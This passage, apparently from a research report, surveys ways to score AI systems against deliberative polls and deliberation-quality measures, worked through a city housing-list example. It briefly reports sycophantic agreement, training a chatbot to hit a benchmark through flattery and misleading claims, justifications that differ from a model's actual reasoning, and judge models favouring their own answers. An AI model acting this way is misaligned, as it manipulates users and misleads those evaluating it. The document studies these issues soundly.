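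The evidence that participants learn from deliberation is mixed. In the AI glasses forum, the share who could define a "hallucination" (a false statement that a language model presents as fact) rose from 38% to 55%, but the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12% to 13%. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab concludes that deliberation clarified terms without necessarily improving people's understanding of how AI works. Participants' final opinions were better informed than their first ones, but they still rested on a limited understanding of the technology.

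Deliberation makes it less likely that people accept something out of ignorance, but a well-briefed majority can still prefer a rule that treats a minority unfairly.

### Turning a poll into a score

The simplest score is the average distance between a system's positions and participants' opinions after deliberation:

Gap = (1/K) Σ |mₖ − dₖ|

Here K is the number of proposals, mₖ is the system's position on proposal k, and dₖ is the participants' average rating of it. Suppose a developer asks a chatbot for its view of three proposals from the 2023 forum, and raters place its answers on the same scale from 0 to 10. The participants' ratings below are the actual American averages, but the chatbot's positions are invented.

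| A chatbot should use past conversations… | Before | After | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| even if the user is not informed | 5.11 | 4.15 | 5.0 |
| if the user is informed | 6.87 | 6.96 | 7.0 |
| if the user is informed and can delete the history | 6.98 | 7.50 | 7.0 |

The chatbot's answers differ by only 0.09 from people's opinions before the forum, but by 0.46 from their considered opinions afterwards. The answers don't reflect people's shift towards wanting greater control over their data.

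An average can hide disagreement. After deliberation, 52% of the Americans opposed using conversations without telling users, 34% were in favour, and 10% were in the middle. A chatbot that always took a middle position would be within a point of the average but would match only one person in ten, so the total variation distance between its answers and people's would be 0.90.

A chatbot's behaviour may also differ from what it says about a proposal. It can agree that users should know how companies use their data while its maker tells them nothing, so scoring behaviour requires examining the product itself.

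For a system that has to apply one rule, such as the housing list, the city could ask participants after deliberation whether they accept each proposed rule, then use the acceptance rates in the formulas for combining groups.

### What the polls on AI have found

Participants in the 2023 forum mostly wanted chatbots to be open about what they do and to let users control their data. Support for using past conversations without telling users fell in all four countries, to between 25% in Germany and 38% in Spain. Between 78% and 88% supported using them if users were informed and could delete their history.

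Some changes suggest that participants had thought about practical trade-offs. The share of Americans who wanted a chatbot to identify itself as a bot in every response fell from 34% to 19%, while support for periodic reminders rose from 27% to 37%. Chang and colleagues also compared people who had used chatbots with people who hadn't. Non-users were generally more cautious, but the gap tended to narrow during the forum.

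Among the Americans who discussed AI glasses, support for letting wearers control what the glasses capture rose from 73% to 86%. For schools and workplaces, however, support for letting the institution set the rules rose from 63% to 80%. The report compares participants with the control group only before the event, so some of the change might have happened without the discussions.

The Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025 asked 503 people in India and the United States about AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part. According to Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to riskier uses with safeguards, such as asking the user to approve an action before it becomes final. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide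 Forum on AI Agents* adds that people in both countries preferred culturally tailored agents, provided that the agents asked users about their preferences instead of guessing from their location or language. Neither summary reports how much opinions changed, so readers can't tell which of these views came from the deliberation.

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has announced a 2026 forum with more companies, but no results seem to be public as of early December 2026. The list of technology polls on *Understanding AI Adoption*, the lab's page for a July 2026 symposium, includes only the 2025 industry forum.

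A poll in October 2025 is closer to the housing example. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a discussion of Colorado's law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, including in housing, healthcare and the workplace. The poll had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The summary describes the design and topics but does not report any changes in opinion.

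The Colorado sample is too small to show much on its own. If opinion is evenly split, the standard error of the difference between its participants and its control group after the event is about 9 percentage points:

√(0.25/52 + 0.25/67) = 0.09

A difference of 15 points could be due to chance. Comparing each person's first and second answers would be more precise, but the poll would still be weak evidence about small groups within Colorado.

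### Comparing chatbots with deliberation

A chatbot can influence its users' opinions as well as express its own. Hewitt and colleagues built DeliberationBench to test whether conversations with chatbots move people's opinions in the same direction as deliberation does. They used 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals cover taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting, and AI chatbots. More than half come from the American part of Meta's 2023 forum.

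The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific and randomly assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anyone. The discussions lasted about ten minutes on average, and participants rated the proposals before and after.

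About 44% of the people who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on the general political questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions. Some of this change is probably noise, since people rarely give the same ratings twice.

The main result is that proposals whose average support rose in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support in the chatbot conversations. The association was statistically significant for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). Among people who had talked about travel, it was not significant for either set. This suggests that the effect came from discussing the topic rather than from merely using a chatbot or answering the survey twice.

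These p-values indicate that the association is unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure its strength. The polls are also a noisy standard. In the American part of the 2023 forum, participants' opinions shifted significantly more than the control group's on only 4 of 36 proposals. Hewitt and colleagues note that such noise tends to make an association look weaker than it is, so the true match may be closer than it appears.

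The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the original deliberative polls. After the chatbot conversations it was 0.03 points wider, which is indistinguishable from no change. The overall spread of opinions narrowed in the polls and widened after the conversations, although the widening wasn't significantly greater than in the control group (p = 0.07). Sycophancy is one possible explanation, since a chatbot may agree with a user where another citizen would object, but the experiment didn't test this.

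A benchmark based only on average shifts would miss a chatbot that pushes groups apart when deliberation brings them together. Suppose two equally large groups start at 4 and 6 on a proposal. Deliberation moves them to 5.2 and 5.8, while a chatbot moves them to 3.5 and 7.5. The overall average rises from 5 to 5.5 in both cases, but deliberation reduces the gap between the groups from 2 points to 0.6, and the chatbot doubles it to 4. Hewitt and colleagues found that the match with the polls held within political parties and among people with similar starting opinions, so the real models didn't behave this badly.

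The six models had very similar effects on opinion, even though people liked some much more than others. Participants rated DeepSeek's model highly for being accurate, compelling and enjoyable, while GPT-5 scored significantly lower than the others on most ratings. User satisfaction is therefore a poor indicator of how a model changes people's minds.

Hewitt and colleagues warn developers not to use DeliberationBench as a training target, because a chatbot can produce the same opinion change as a deliberative poll by very different means. A company could train a model to push users towards the polls' results with flattery and misleading claims. The model would score well, but its conversations would lack the features that make deliberation a good standard. A chatbot might also give better information than the original briefing and move people in the opposite direction, and penalising it for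 that would be a mistake. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences individually, and consider those that benefit the model's maker especially worrying.

### Can language models replace the participants?

Deliberative polls are expensive to run with real citizens. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the Korean university KAIST, tested six language models as substitutes. The researchers gave the models 640 personas, profiles of invented Koreans with details such as age, education and region. Each persona chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions, and the researchers compared the answers with national surveys of about 3,000 people each.

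The main model, GPT-6-sol, gave answers that differed from the survey results for demographic groups by 29 percentage points on average. For example, 98% of its personas chose looser income limits on housing loans over special access to new homes for young families, compared with 53% of real people. The personas were also too similar to each other. On three questions that used the original survey format, two personas with the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same pair of answers 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for real people.

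The personas also didn't reliably show which groups were more supportive of a policy. They matched the direction of the real difference in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51, with ties in the other 10. The average error fell from 41 points with no persona to 30 with basic demographic facts, but a full life story didn't reduce it further (31 points). None of the other five models was more than 8 points closer to the public than GPT-6-sol, and none matched the direction in a majority of comparisons.

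A simulation could start from the wrong opinions and still show how discussion changes them. To test this, Jang and colleagues had groups of six agents, three on each side, debate for three rounds. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed their position, and the debates scored well on standard measures of discussion quality.

The researchers repeated the experiment with agents who could see only their own earlier statements. Their final positions were nearly the same as those of the agents who had debated. On the housing question, an average of 5.70 out of six agents supported the first position after a debate and 5.55 after an isolated monologue. In five of the six models, the average difference across questions was small enough to rule out an effect of more than half an agent per group. Other agents had some influence on individual groups, but most of the change in opinion didn't require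 them.

Another experiment suggests that the agents discounted each other's arguments. Jang and colleagues gave them the same counterargument but varied its stated source. GPT-6-sol's agents switched sides 75% of the time when the argument had no source, 18% when it supposedly came from another participant, and 93% when it was labelled as their own previous statement.

The researchers also compared simulated deliberation with a real deliberative poll. In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors at Shin-Kori. Jang and colleagues created 498 agents from the records of real people who had answered the first survey. They gave the agents short summaries of both sides' arguments and had them debate in groups of six. The table shows the share in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side:

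| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After isolated monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57% | 59% | 59% | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47% | 41% | 44% | 46% |
| GPT-6-luna | 70% | 63% | 45% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43% | 39% | 49% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 29% | 34% | 31% | 28% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51% | 35% | 37% | 46% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89% | 61% | 43% | 49% |

The real panel backed the reactors, but all six simulations ended with a majority against them. The models correctly stated the panel's recommendation when the researchers asked them directly, so they didn't fail for lack of that knowledge.

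The real panel's opinions changed more than the table shows, because its percentages leave out undecided people. The undecided fell from 35.8% of the panel in the first survey to 3.3% in the last. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming construction rose from about 37% to 57%, and opposition rose from about 28% to 39%. Information and discussion helped many people form an opinion, even though the balance between the two sides barely moved.

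The simulation left out much of the real event. The citizens had three days of discussion with experts and moderators, while the agents had two short summaries and three rounds of debate. Each agent's profile contained only five facts, and the researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning. The agents did better at identifying which groups were more supportive of the reactors, and were right in at least 17 of 21 comparisons in every model. Better simulations may be possible, but for now the results are strong evidence against using simulated deliberation as the standard in a metric. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulations to find arguments for people to consider, although they haven't tested whether those arguments reflect the range of real people's views.

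### How far to trust the standard

Whoever pays for a poll can influence what people discuss. Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum, and Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes the 2025 forum as gathering feedback on questions the industry is already considering. The proposals about AI glasses included "I should control when AI is processing my environment", which is worded from the wearer's point of view. Participants brought up bystanders' privacy on their own, but strong support for the wearer's control doesn't show that the people being recorded would accept it.

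A company's questions are often worth asking, and deliberation lets participants raise concerns the company missed. But those concerns affect the score only if they become proposals that people can rate. A city could let tenants' groups, newcomers and housing staff each add proposals before the first survey.

The briefing can also favour one side. Outside groups and academics checked the materials for the industry forum, but Hewitt and colleagues accept that no selection of information is completely neutral. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all ten national samples from Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025, by 1 to 12 points. This might reflect a favourable briefing, or participants might have become more comfortable with AI as they learned about it. The materials weren't simply promotional, since American participants in 2023 also became more likely to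 say that chatbots repeat biases in their training data (from 57% to 69%).

The city could test for briefing bias by randomly giving half the participants a briefing written by supporters of rule P and the other half one written by supporters of rule Q. If both halves reach similar conclusions after discussion, the briefing probably doesn't determine the result. With 150 people in each half, the city would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 16 points, though it could miss a smaller one.

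People may also go along with their group or its moderator. In the AI glasses forum, more than 90% agreed that the platform gave everyone an opportunity to take part, but 20% agreed that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. Answering the final survey in private reduces the pressure to conform, and organisers can check whether groups tend to move towards their own initial majority.

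Group influence makes the results less precise as well. If members of the same group end up with similar opinions, each extra member adds less information. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the group size and ρ measures how similar opinions are within groups. With groups of ten and a ρ of only 0.05, the design effect is 1.45, so a sample of 202 people is about as informative as 139 independent people.

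The results of a deliberative poll also go out of date. Among Americans, 54% thought AI had a positive impact on their lives after the 2023 forum, compared with 47% after the 2025 forum on AI glasses. The October 2025 poll covered proposals in Colorado's AI law, but the state has since replaced that part of its code with Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*. Hewitt and colleagues left immigration and several other issues out of their benchmark because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. Researchers who base a score on a deliberative poll should therefore state when the poll took place and repeat it when the facts change.

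A bigger difficulty for scoring decisions is that most proposals are too general to settle individual cases. After the 2023 forum, 62% of American participants agreed that chatbots should draw on the views of a user's national organisations unless those views conflict with human rights or marginalise some groups. People who agree on this can still disagree about which views conflict with human rights or marginalise a group. Similarly, residents may agree that need should come first on the housing list but disagree about whether a family in a damp flat needs a home more than a man sleeping on a friend's sofa.

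The city could add specific cases to both surveys, such as 20 pairs of invented applicants, and ask participants which applicant in each pair should get the next flat. It could then check how often the system's choice matches the majority's choice after deliberation. If they match on 16 pairs, the system scores 0.80. The city should also examine the other four pairs. If the system ranked a newcomer too low in all four, it may be treating newcomers unfairly despite its high score.

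## Scoring the reasons an AI system gives

To score the reasons in the city's letters, researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on how many people accept those reasons, and raters who can apply it consistently.

### What a reason has to do

Like Rawls, T. M. Scanlon and Habermas hold that a decision must be justifiable to the people it affects. Scanlon tests moral principles by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject them. Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003) explain in *Measuring Political Deliberation* that, for Habermas, a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect accepts its consequences, including the side effects. Habermas also wants those people to take part in the discussion themselves, rather than have someone else imagine their objections.

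Suppose the housing system tells an applicant that she ranks below her neighbour because he has waited longer. A score for this reason should check four things:

- **Truth:** The neighbour did in fact apply first.
- **Relevance:** His application date matters under rule P, whereas his polite emails to the housing office would not.
- **Sufficiency:** The reason is enough to support the decision. If they applied on the same day, the date settles nothing, because rule P breaks ties by need.
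- **Acceptability across values:** People who disagree about values can accept the premises. The letter assumes that waiting gives someone a claim to a flat, which some residents deny.

The city can check the first of these against its records, but it can't check the last without asking people.

### The Discourse Quality Index

Steenbergen and colleagues based the Discourse Quality Index on Habermas's theory and designed it for political debates. Trained readers, called coders, rate each speech that proposes what should or shouldn't be decided, using seven scales.

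The scale for level of justification comes closest to scoring reasons. A speaker gets 0 for giving no reason, 1 for giving a reason without connecting it to the proposal, 2 for giving one complete reason, and 3 for giving two or more. In a 1998 debate in the British House of Commons, one member got a 2 for arguing that taxing men and women separately would give abused women the courage to leave home. Another suggested that people could spend their childcare allowance on washing machines if they didn't have to provide receipts. Her speech got a 1 because she gave no evidence that they would.

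To see how the other scales work, suppose the housing system writes this case for rule P:

> The city should rank applicants by waiting time. People who have waited for years have been remarkably patient. They have planned their lives around their place in the queue, so letting others pass them would break a promise they relied on. The households that have waited longest are also the most overcrowded, so a queue does the most good for the city as a whole. Newcomers are right that some of them need a home urgently, and we propose setting aside one flat in ten for emergencies.

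A coder might score it like this:

| Scale | Lowest code | Highest code | This statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: someone disrupts the speaker | 1: the speaker takes part normally | 1 |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason | 3: at least two complete reasons | 3 |
| Content of justification | 0: interests of particular groups | 2: the common good | 0 and 2 |
| Respect for groups the policy would help | 0: only negative remarks | 2: at least one positive remark | 2 |
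| Respect for other people's demands | 0: only negative remarks | 2: at least one positive remark | 1 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them | 3: acknowledges and values them | 3 |
| Constructive politics | 0: no attempt at compromise | 2: a compromise that fits the agenda | 2 |

The content scale allows several codes at once, and the statement mentions both particular groups and the good of the whole city. It scores 1 for respect for other people's demands because it contains no praise or criticism of rule Q itself.

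Steenbergen and colleagues scored each speech in the Commons debate by adding its level of justification, its respect for groups and one point for any appeal to the common good. The maximum is 6, and speeches averaged about 4. The housing statement scores 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

Suppose the city's records show that the households that have waited longest are not the most overcrowded. The codes stay the same, because the index doesn't check facts. If the city deletes the false sentence, the statement has only one complete reason and no appeal to the common good, so its score drops by a third, to 2 + 2 + 0 = 4.

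Steenbergen and colleagues acknowledge that the index does not measure the substance of arguments. It also does not measure sincerity, because coders can't observe what speakers really want. An AI system raises a similar problem, since the reason in its letter may not be the one that produced the decision.

### How well coders agree

Two of the index's creators coded the 56 relevant speeches in the Commons debate separately. They gave the same code for level of justification 73% of the time. Some agreement happens by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

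κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the coders agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. Kappa was 0.615 for level of justification, which implies about 30% agreement by chance. For respect for counterarguments, the coders agreed 89% of the time, but kappa was only 0.559. Most speeches had no counterargument to respond to, so coders would often agree by chance.

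These figures are respectable, but the creators of a scale are likely to apply it more consistently than others would. In a later book chapter, *Conclusion and research outlook*, Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues (2009) caution that these tests don't establish validity. According to Bächtiger and Lindell, research has not produced thresholds for high and low quality. The index can show that one statement scores higher than another, but not that either is good enough to justify a decision.

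### AQuA, an automated version

Hand-coding is slow, so researchers have trained language models to do similar work. In *AQuA*, Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2024) combine 20 features of an online comment, such as justification, proposed solutions and sarcasm, into one score. They trained a separate add-on to a language model for each feature, using about 13,000 German Facebook comments that experts had coded from 0 to 3.

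To decide how much each feature should count, they used 1,742 comments that crowd workers had also judged as enriching the discussion or not. The weight of a feature is the correlation between the experts' codes for it and the crowd's judgement. The raw score is a weighted sum, which the formula then rescales to run from 0 to 5:

s = Σ wₖfₖ

AQuA = 5 × (s + 1.67) / (4.99 + 1.67)

Here fₖ is the predicted code for feature k and wₖ is its weight. Proposing a solution has the largest weight (0.395), followed by justification (0.290). Sarcasm has a weight of −0.152 and insults −0.059. A comment with the top code for relevance, factual claims, justification and proposed solutions, and 0 for everything else, scores 3.68. Removing the solution lowers the score to 2.79, while adding a clear insult to the original comment lowers it only to 3.55.

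Some of the weights are based on very little data. References to other users' personal characteristics have a weight of 0.211, higher than the weight for relevance, but only one of the 178 comments checked for them contained any. Discrimination has a slightly positive weight, based on eight comments. When Behrendt and colleagues applied AQuA to a European deliberative poll, one of the three highest-scoring contributions received the top code for discrimination, although the speaker was arguing for giving persecuted people asylum. The three lowest-scoring contributions were all questions, including one asking whether the group was discussing migration quotas. Such questions help a discussion progress, but they contain few of the features that raise the score.

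AQuA also checks whether a comment makes a factual claim, but not whether the claim is true. This omission matters more for AI systems than for Facebook users because a language model can easily produce a polite, relevant statement with several reasons and a proposal. Flechtner found that groups of language models scored almost as high on AQuA as human participants in a deliberative poll (2.94 compared with 2.98).

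*Supporting Online Discussions* (2024) describes a participation platform that uses AQuA to identify high-quality comments, a task where an occasional mistake does little harm. Newer work uses general-purpose language models as coders. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) adapts the seven scales to online chat and uses a language model to apply them. *From DQI to C-DQI* (2026) generates the coding instructions automatically and treats agreement between different models as a sign that the instructions are reliable. However, models trained on similar text may agree because they make the same mistakes.

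### Asking the questions an argument invites

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) tests whether a model can defend its decision under questioning. It uses the philosopher Douglas Walton's argument schemes, which are common patterns of argument such as appealing to an expert, an established rule or the consequences of an action. Each scheme has critical questions about its weak points. For example, someone who appeals to an expert should be able to say whether other experts agree.

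The test uses 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly correct answer and has four steps:

1. A model decides what to do. The researchers separate the reasoning it produced before the decision from the justification it gives afterwards.
2. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identifies the main argument scheme and adapts its critical questions to the dilemma.
3. The first model answers the questions.
4. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score the defence.

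The judges score each answer for acceptability (whether its claims are reasonable to believe), relevance (whether the claims bear on the conclusion) and grounds (whether the claims together give enough reason to accept it). They also score the defence as a whole. The researchers run steps 2 to 4 separately for the reasoning and the justification.

In the housing case, a system might argue that the city values keeping promises and should therefore adopt rule P, which keeps the promise of the queue. This is value-based practical reasoning, the most common scheme in the study. The critical questions might include whether rule P conflicts with another of the city's values, such as protecting children, and whether a different rule could keep the promise with fewer drawbacks. A system that argued for rule Q would face different questions, and either system could score well.

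A defence fails if it gets the lowest score on any dimension other than the stability of the model's position, which the researchers report separately. The results for the nine models were:

| Model | Average score (0–1) | Defences that failed | Judges disagreed about failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% | 1.3% |
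| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% | 3.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 4.3% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 12.8% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% | 29.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro have the same average score, but one failed more than ten times as often as the other. A city choosing between systems would therefore need both the average score and the failure rate.

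The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed. Failures made up 18.2% of the scores, and two judges who each marked that share as failures at random would agree about 70% of the time, so the kappa is roughly 0.65. Agreement was weaker for the two models that failed most. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same calculation gives a kappa of about 0.4. A person settled each disagreement, which makes the final failure rates more trustworthy than either judge's rates alone. Llama 3.3's figures are less reliable because its answers often didn't follow the required format and the judges sometimes scored the wrong text.

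### Hedging and fair concessions

Most failed defences fell short on their grounds or on whether the defence as a whole answered the questions adequately. Few were irrelevant or incoherent. Failed defences were about as long as strong ones but hedged more. Words such as "might", "perhaps" and "could" made up about 1.3% of the text in defences with weak grounds and 0.9% in the rest. Models usually kept their position but qualified it once the questions began. Only 2.1% of scores recorded that a model had contradicted or abandoned its original argument.

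The rubric (the criteria the judges apply) lowers a system's score when it narrows its claim, even when narrowing it is right. Suppose a system defends rule P, and a critical question mentions a family who will be homeless next week. The system answers that need should perhaps come first in such a case. Its argument for rule P now looks weaker, so it may lose points for grounds, even though the family might consider this answer the fairest thing the system has said.

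Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that qualifying a claim can be a legitimate step towards agreement when the other side can accept or reject it. Their test has no other side, since the dilemmas address nobody in particular and a judge model generates the questions. A judge model also determines whether a claim is "acceptable", so the score doesn't show whether people with different values would accept it.

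Henselmans and colleagues recommend tests that include the affected people, so that a fair concession can count in a model's favour and a sycophantic one against it. The city could try this by having a newcomer and a long-settled resident separately challenge the same decision. If the system tells the newcomer that need should count for more and the resident that waiting time should, it is probably agreeing with whoever is asking. If it makes the same exception for emergencies in both conversations, the concession is more likely to reflect a consistent position.

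### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Henselmans and colleagues also found that models defended their earlier reasoning slightly better than the justifications they gave afterwards, by 0.002 to 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the dimension scored. The study's design may explain part of this difference, because models could see both texts when defending their reasoning but only the justification when defending their justification. The comparison excludes GPT-5.4, whose developer encrypts its reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it uses summaries that may not be faithful to the original reasoning.

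The change in the type of argument is more worrying. Every model used a different type of argument in its justification than in its reasoning on at least a fifth of the dilemmas, and Llama 3.3 did so on 42%. Arguments from consequences rose from about 8% of cases in the reasoning to 16% in the justifications. Only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified the arguments, so some of the changes could be classification errors.

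A decision can be harder to contest when the system justifies it with a different kind of argument from the one it used. Suppose the system ranks an applicant low because it treats the order of the queue as a promise, but tells her in its letter that the ranking reduces overcrowding. Even if she proved that it doesn't, the system's original reason for ranking her low would remain, so a high score for the letter would be of little use to her.

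### What a judge model adds

A judge model's score depends on the judge as well as the text. In the debates that Jang and colleagues simulated with Korean personas, GPT-6-sol scored the justification in its own debates at 2.75 out of 3 on a scale adapted from the Discourse Quality Index. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same debates an average of 1.95, so the study's main results include only these two judges' scores.

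The independent judges didn't agree closely with each other either. Their kappa, weighted to give partial credit for near misses, was 0.66 for respect but only 0.27 for justification. Two of the researchers then scored 105 of the 630 speeches. Their kappa for justification was 0.19, and their average scores were 1.36 and 2.39. Replacing the judge models with people would therefore not have solved the problem. The scale needs clearer instructions or more training for those who use it, at least for short speeches like these.

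The scores also did not reflect whether the agents had listened to each other. Agents that saw only their own earlier statements scored 2.15 for justification, slightly higher than the 1.95 for agents in real debates. In another comparison, debates in which no agent changed sides scored about the same for justification as debates in which 47% of agents did, and much higher for respect.

GPT-6-sol scored only its own debates, so its high score could reflect a preference for its own writing or generosity towards all models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) separates these explanations in a study of medical answers. Each judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, and the effect remained after the analysis adjusted for generosity. Seven of the eight judges still showed this bias without a rubric. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly,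 so hiding the names offers little protection. Judges favoured answers from related models about as much as their own.

AI judges can favor their own answers even when the criteria are strict and factual. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested judges on criteria that a program could check. When an answer failed a criterion, judges could be more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written it themselves. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 10% of other models' failures might pass more than 15% of its own. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. Combining several judges reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

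Self-preference probably doesn't explain the differences in failure rates that Henselmans and colleagues found, even though both judges were among the models tested. As judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 failed Claude's defences for not answering the questions adequately about equally often, and they disagreed on only 0.5% of GPT-5.4's defences. Still, the city should choose judges from a developer other than the housing system's, and have people check a sample of the scores.

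### Who writes the criteria

Developers can also use a model to write the rubric. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, examined how much this changes the results. They used MoReBench, a benchmark with 500 public moral dilemmas and a human-written rubric for each. They had 11 language models write rubrics for the same dilemmas, then found 5,181 pairs in which a human criterion and a model's criterion made much the same point. A judge model applied both criteria in each pair to the same answer.

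| | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict from both criteria | 4,294 |
| Passed the model's criterion only | 651 |
| Passed the human criterion only | 236 |

The verdicts differed in 17% of pairs. Overall, answers met 81.4% of the human criteria and 89.4% of the models' criteria. The human criteria often contained extra requirements, such as doing something "honestly", or combined several conditions.

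A person writing a criterion for the housing letter might require it to explain honestly how the rule affects newcomers and why the city considers this acceptable. A model might require the letter to consider the effect on newcomers. A letter that says "we have considered the effect on newcomers" could meet the model's criterion but fail the person's.

Zhu and Lazar argue that many human criteria violate the benchmark's instructions, which call for criteria that most good answers would meet. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite the overly specific ones and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. This altered 44% of the human criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3. They conclude that the original scores understated the models' moral reasoning ability.

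That is plausible for criteria that demand one particular line of argument, but the rewriting may also have removed requirements that mattered. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 on the new criteria, close to the top score of 91.8, so these easier criteria separate weak and strong models less well. Language models matched the criteria, rewrote them and judged the answers, so the experiment can't show which version of the criteria is closer to what careful people would accept.

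The rubrics also covered different things. Zhu and Lazar looked at 100 dilemmas where the human rubrics seemed to have the most points that the models' rubrics lacked. Even in these dilemmas, the models' rubrics had more than twice as many unique points as the human ones. Many of the models' unique points were about how to present an answer, such as framing the dilemma in a balanced way or suggesting practical steps. The human rubrics had more unique points about effects on careers, finances and reputations (152, compared with 85 in the models' rubrics).

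The city could combine the two by having a model draft criteria and asking residents from groups A, B and C to add what is missing. It could then score a set of letters with both the model's original criteria and the residents' version. Residents would read every letter where the two verdicts differ. They would also read a random sample of the others, because a bad letter can pass under both versions.

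## Measuring whether people's reasons and choices fit together

Scoring a letter shows how well one text defends a decision, but not whether the residents who argued over that decision understand why they disagree. To measure that, political scientists have an index that compares how far people agree on the relevant reasons with how far they agree on what to do.

### Disagreeing for reasons that everyone understands

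Suppose a long-settled resident wants flats to go to whoever has waited longest, and a newcomer wants them to go to whoever needs them most. Both accept that breaking a promise is bad and that damp flats make children ill, and both see that they disagree about which matters more. They have reached a meta-consensus, which is agreement on what the issue involves and how the considerations bear on it, rather than on what to do.

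Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007), in *The Ends of Deliberation*, proposed meta-consensus as an ideal outcome of deliberation. Earlier theorists had hoped for full consensus, but critics pointed out that a group can also reach consensus by wearing down its minority. Flechtner (2025), in *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, describes three forms of meta-consensus:

- **Normative:** People agree on which values are legitimate, such as keeping promises and relieving hardship.
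- **Epistemic:** They agree on which beliefs are credible, such as the effect of damp on health.
- **Preference:** They agree on which options deserve consideration.

If people share an understanding of how reasons lead to choices, any two residents surveyed should agree on the rule about as much as they agree on the considerations.

### The Deliberative Reason Index

Simon Niemeyer and Francesco Veri developed the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) to measure this pattern, and the book chapter *Deliberative reason index* presents it as a property of a group rather than of any one member. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, applied it to 19 forums, including an Australian citizens' jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest. The calculation has four steps:

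1. Each person rates 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations. One in the rainforest case was that erosion from the road was permanently damaging coral reefs.
2. Each person ranks a short list of options. The jury had five, from surfacing the road to closing it.
3. For every pair of people, researchers calculate one correlation between their ratings of the considerations and another between their rankings of the options. A correlation is 1 if two people put everything in the same order, −1 if their orders are opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated.
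4. Researchers take the gap between the two correlations for each pair, then average the gaps.

Flechtner gives this formula:

DRI = 1 − (2/N) Σ |c − p|

Here N is the number of pairs, c is a pair's correlation on considerations and p is its correlation on preferences. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla rate the considerations about housing and rank six possible rules:

| Pair | Considerations (c) | Preferences (p) | Gap |
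|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Ana and Carla | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Ben and Carla | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The gaps add up to 0.8, so the DRI is 1 − (2/3) × 0.8 = 0.47. Ana and Carla count as perfectly consistent, even though they don't agree on much, because they agree on the rules exactly as much as on the considerations. Ben and Carla lower the score because they disagree about the considerations but lean towards similar rules.

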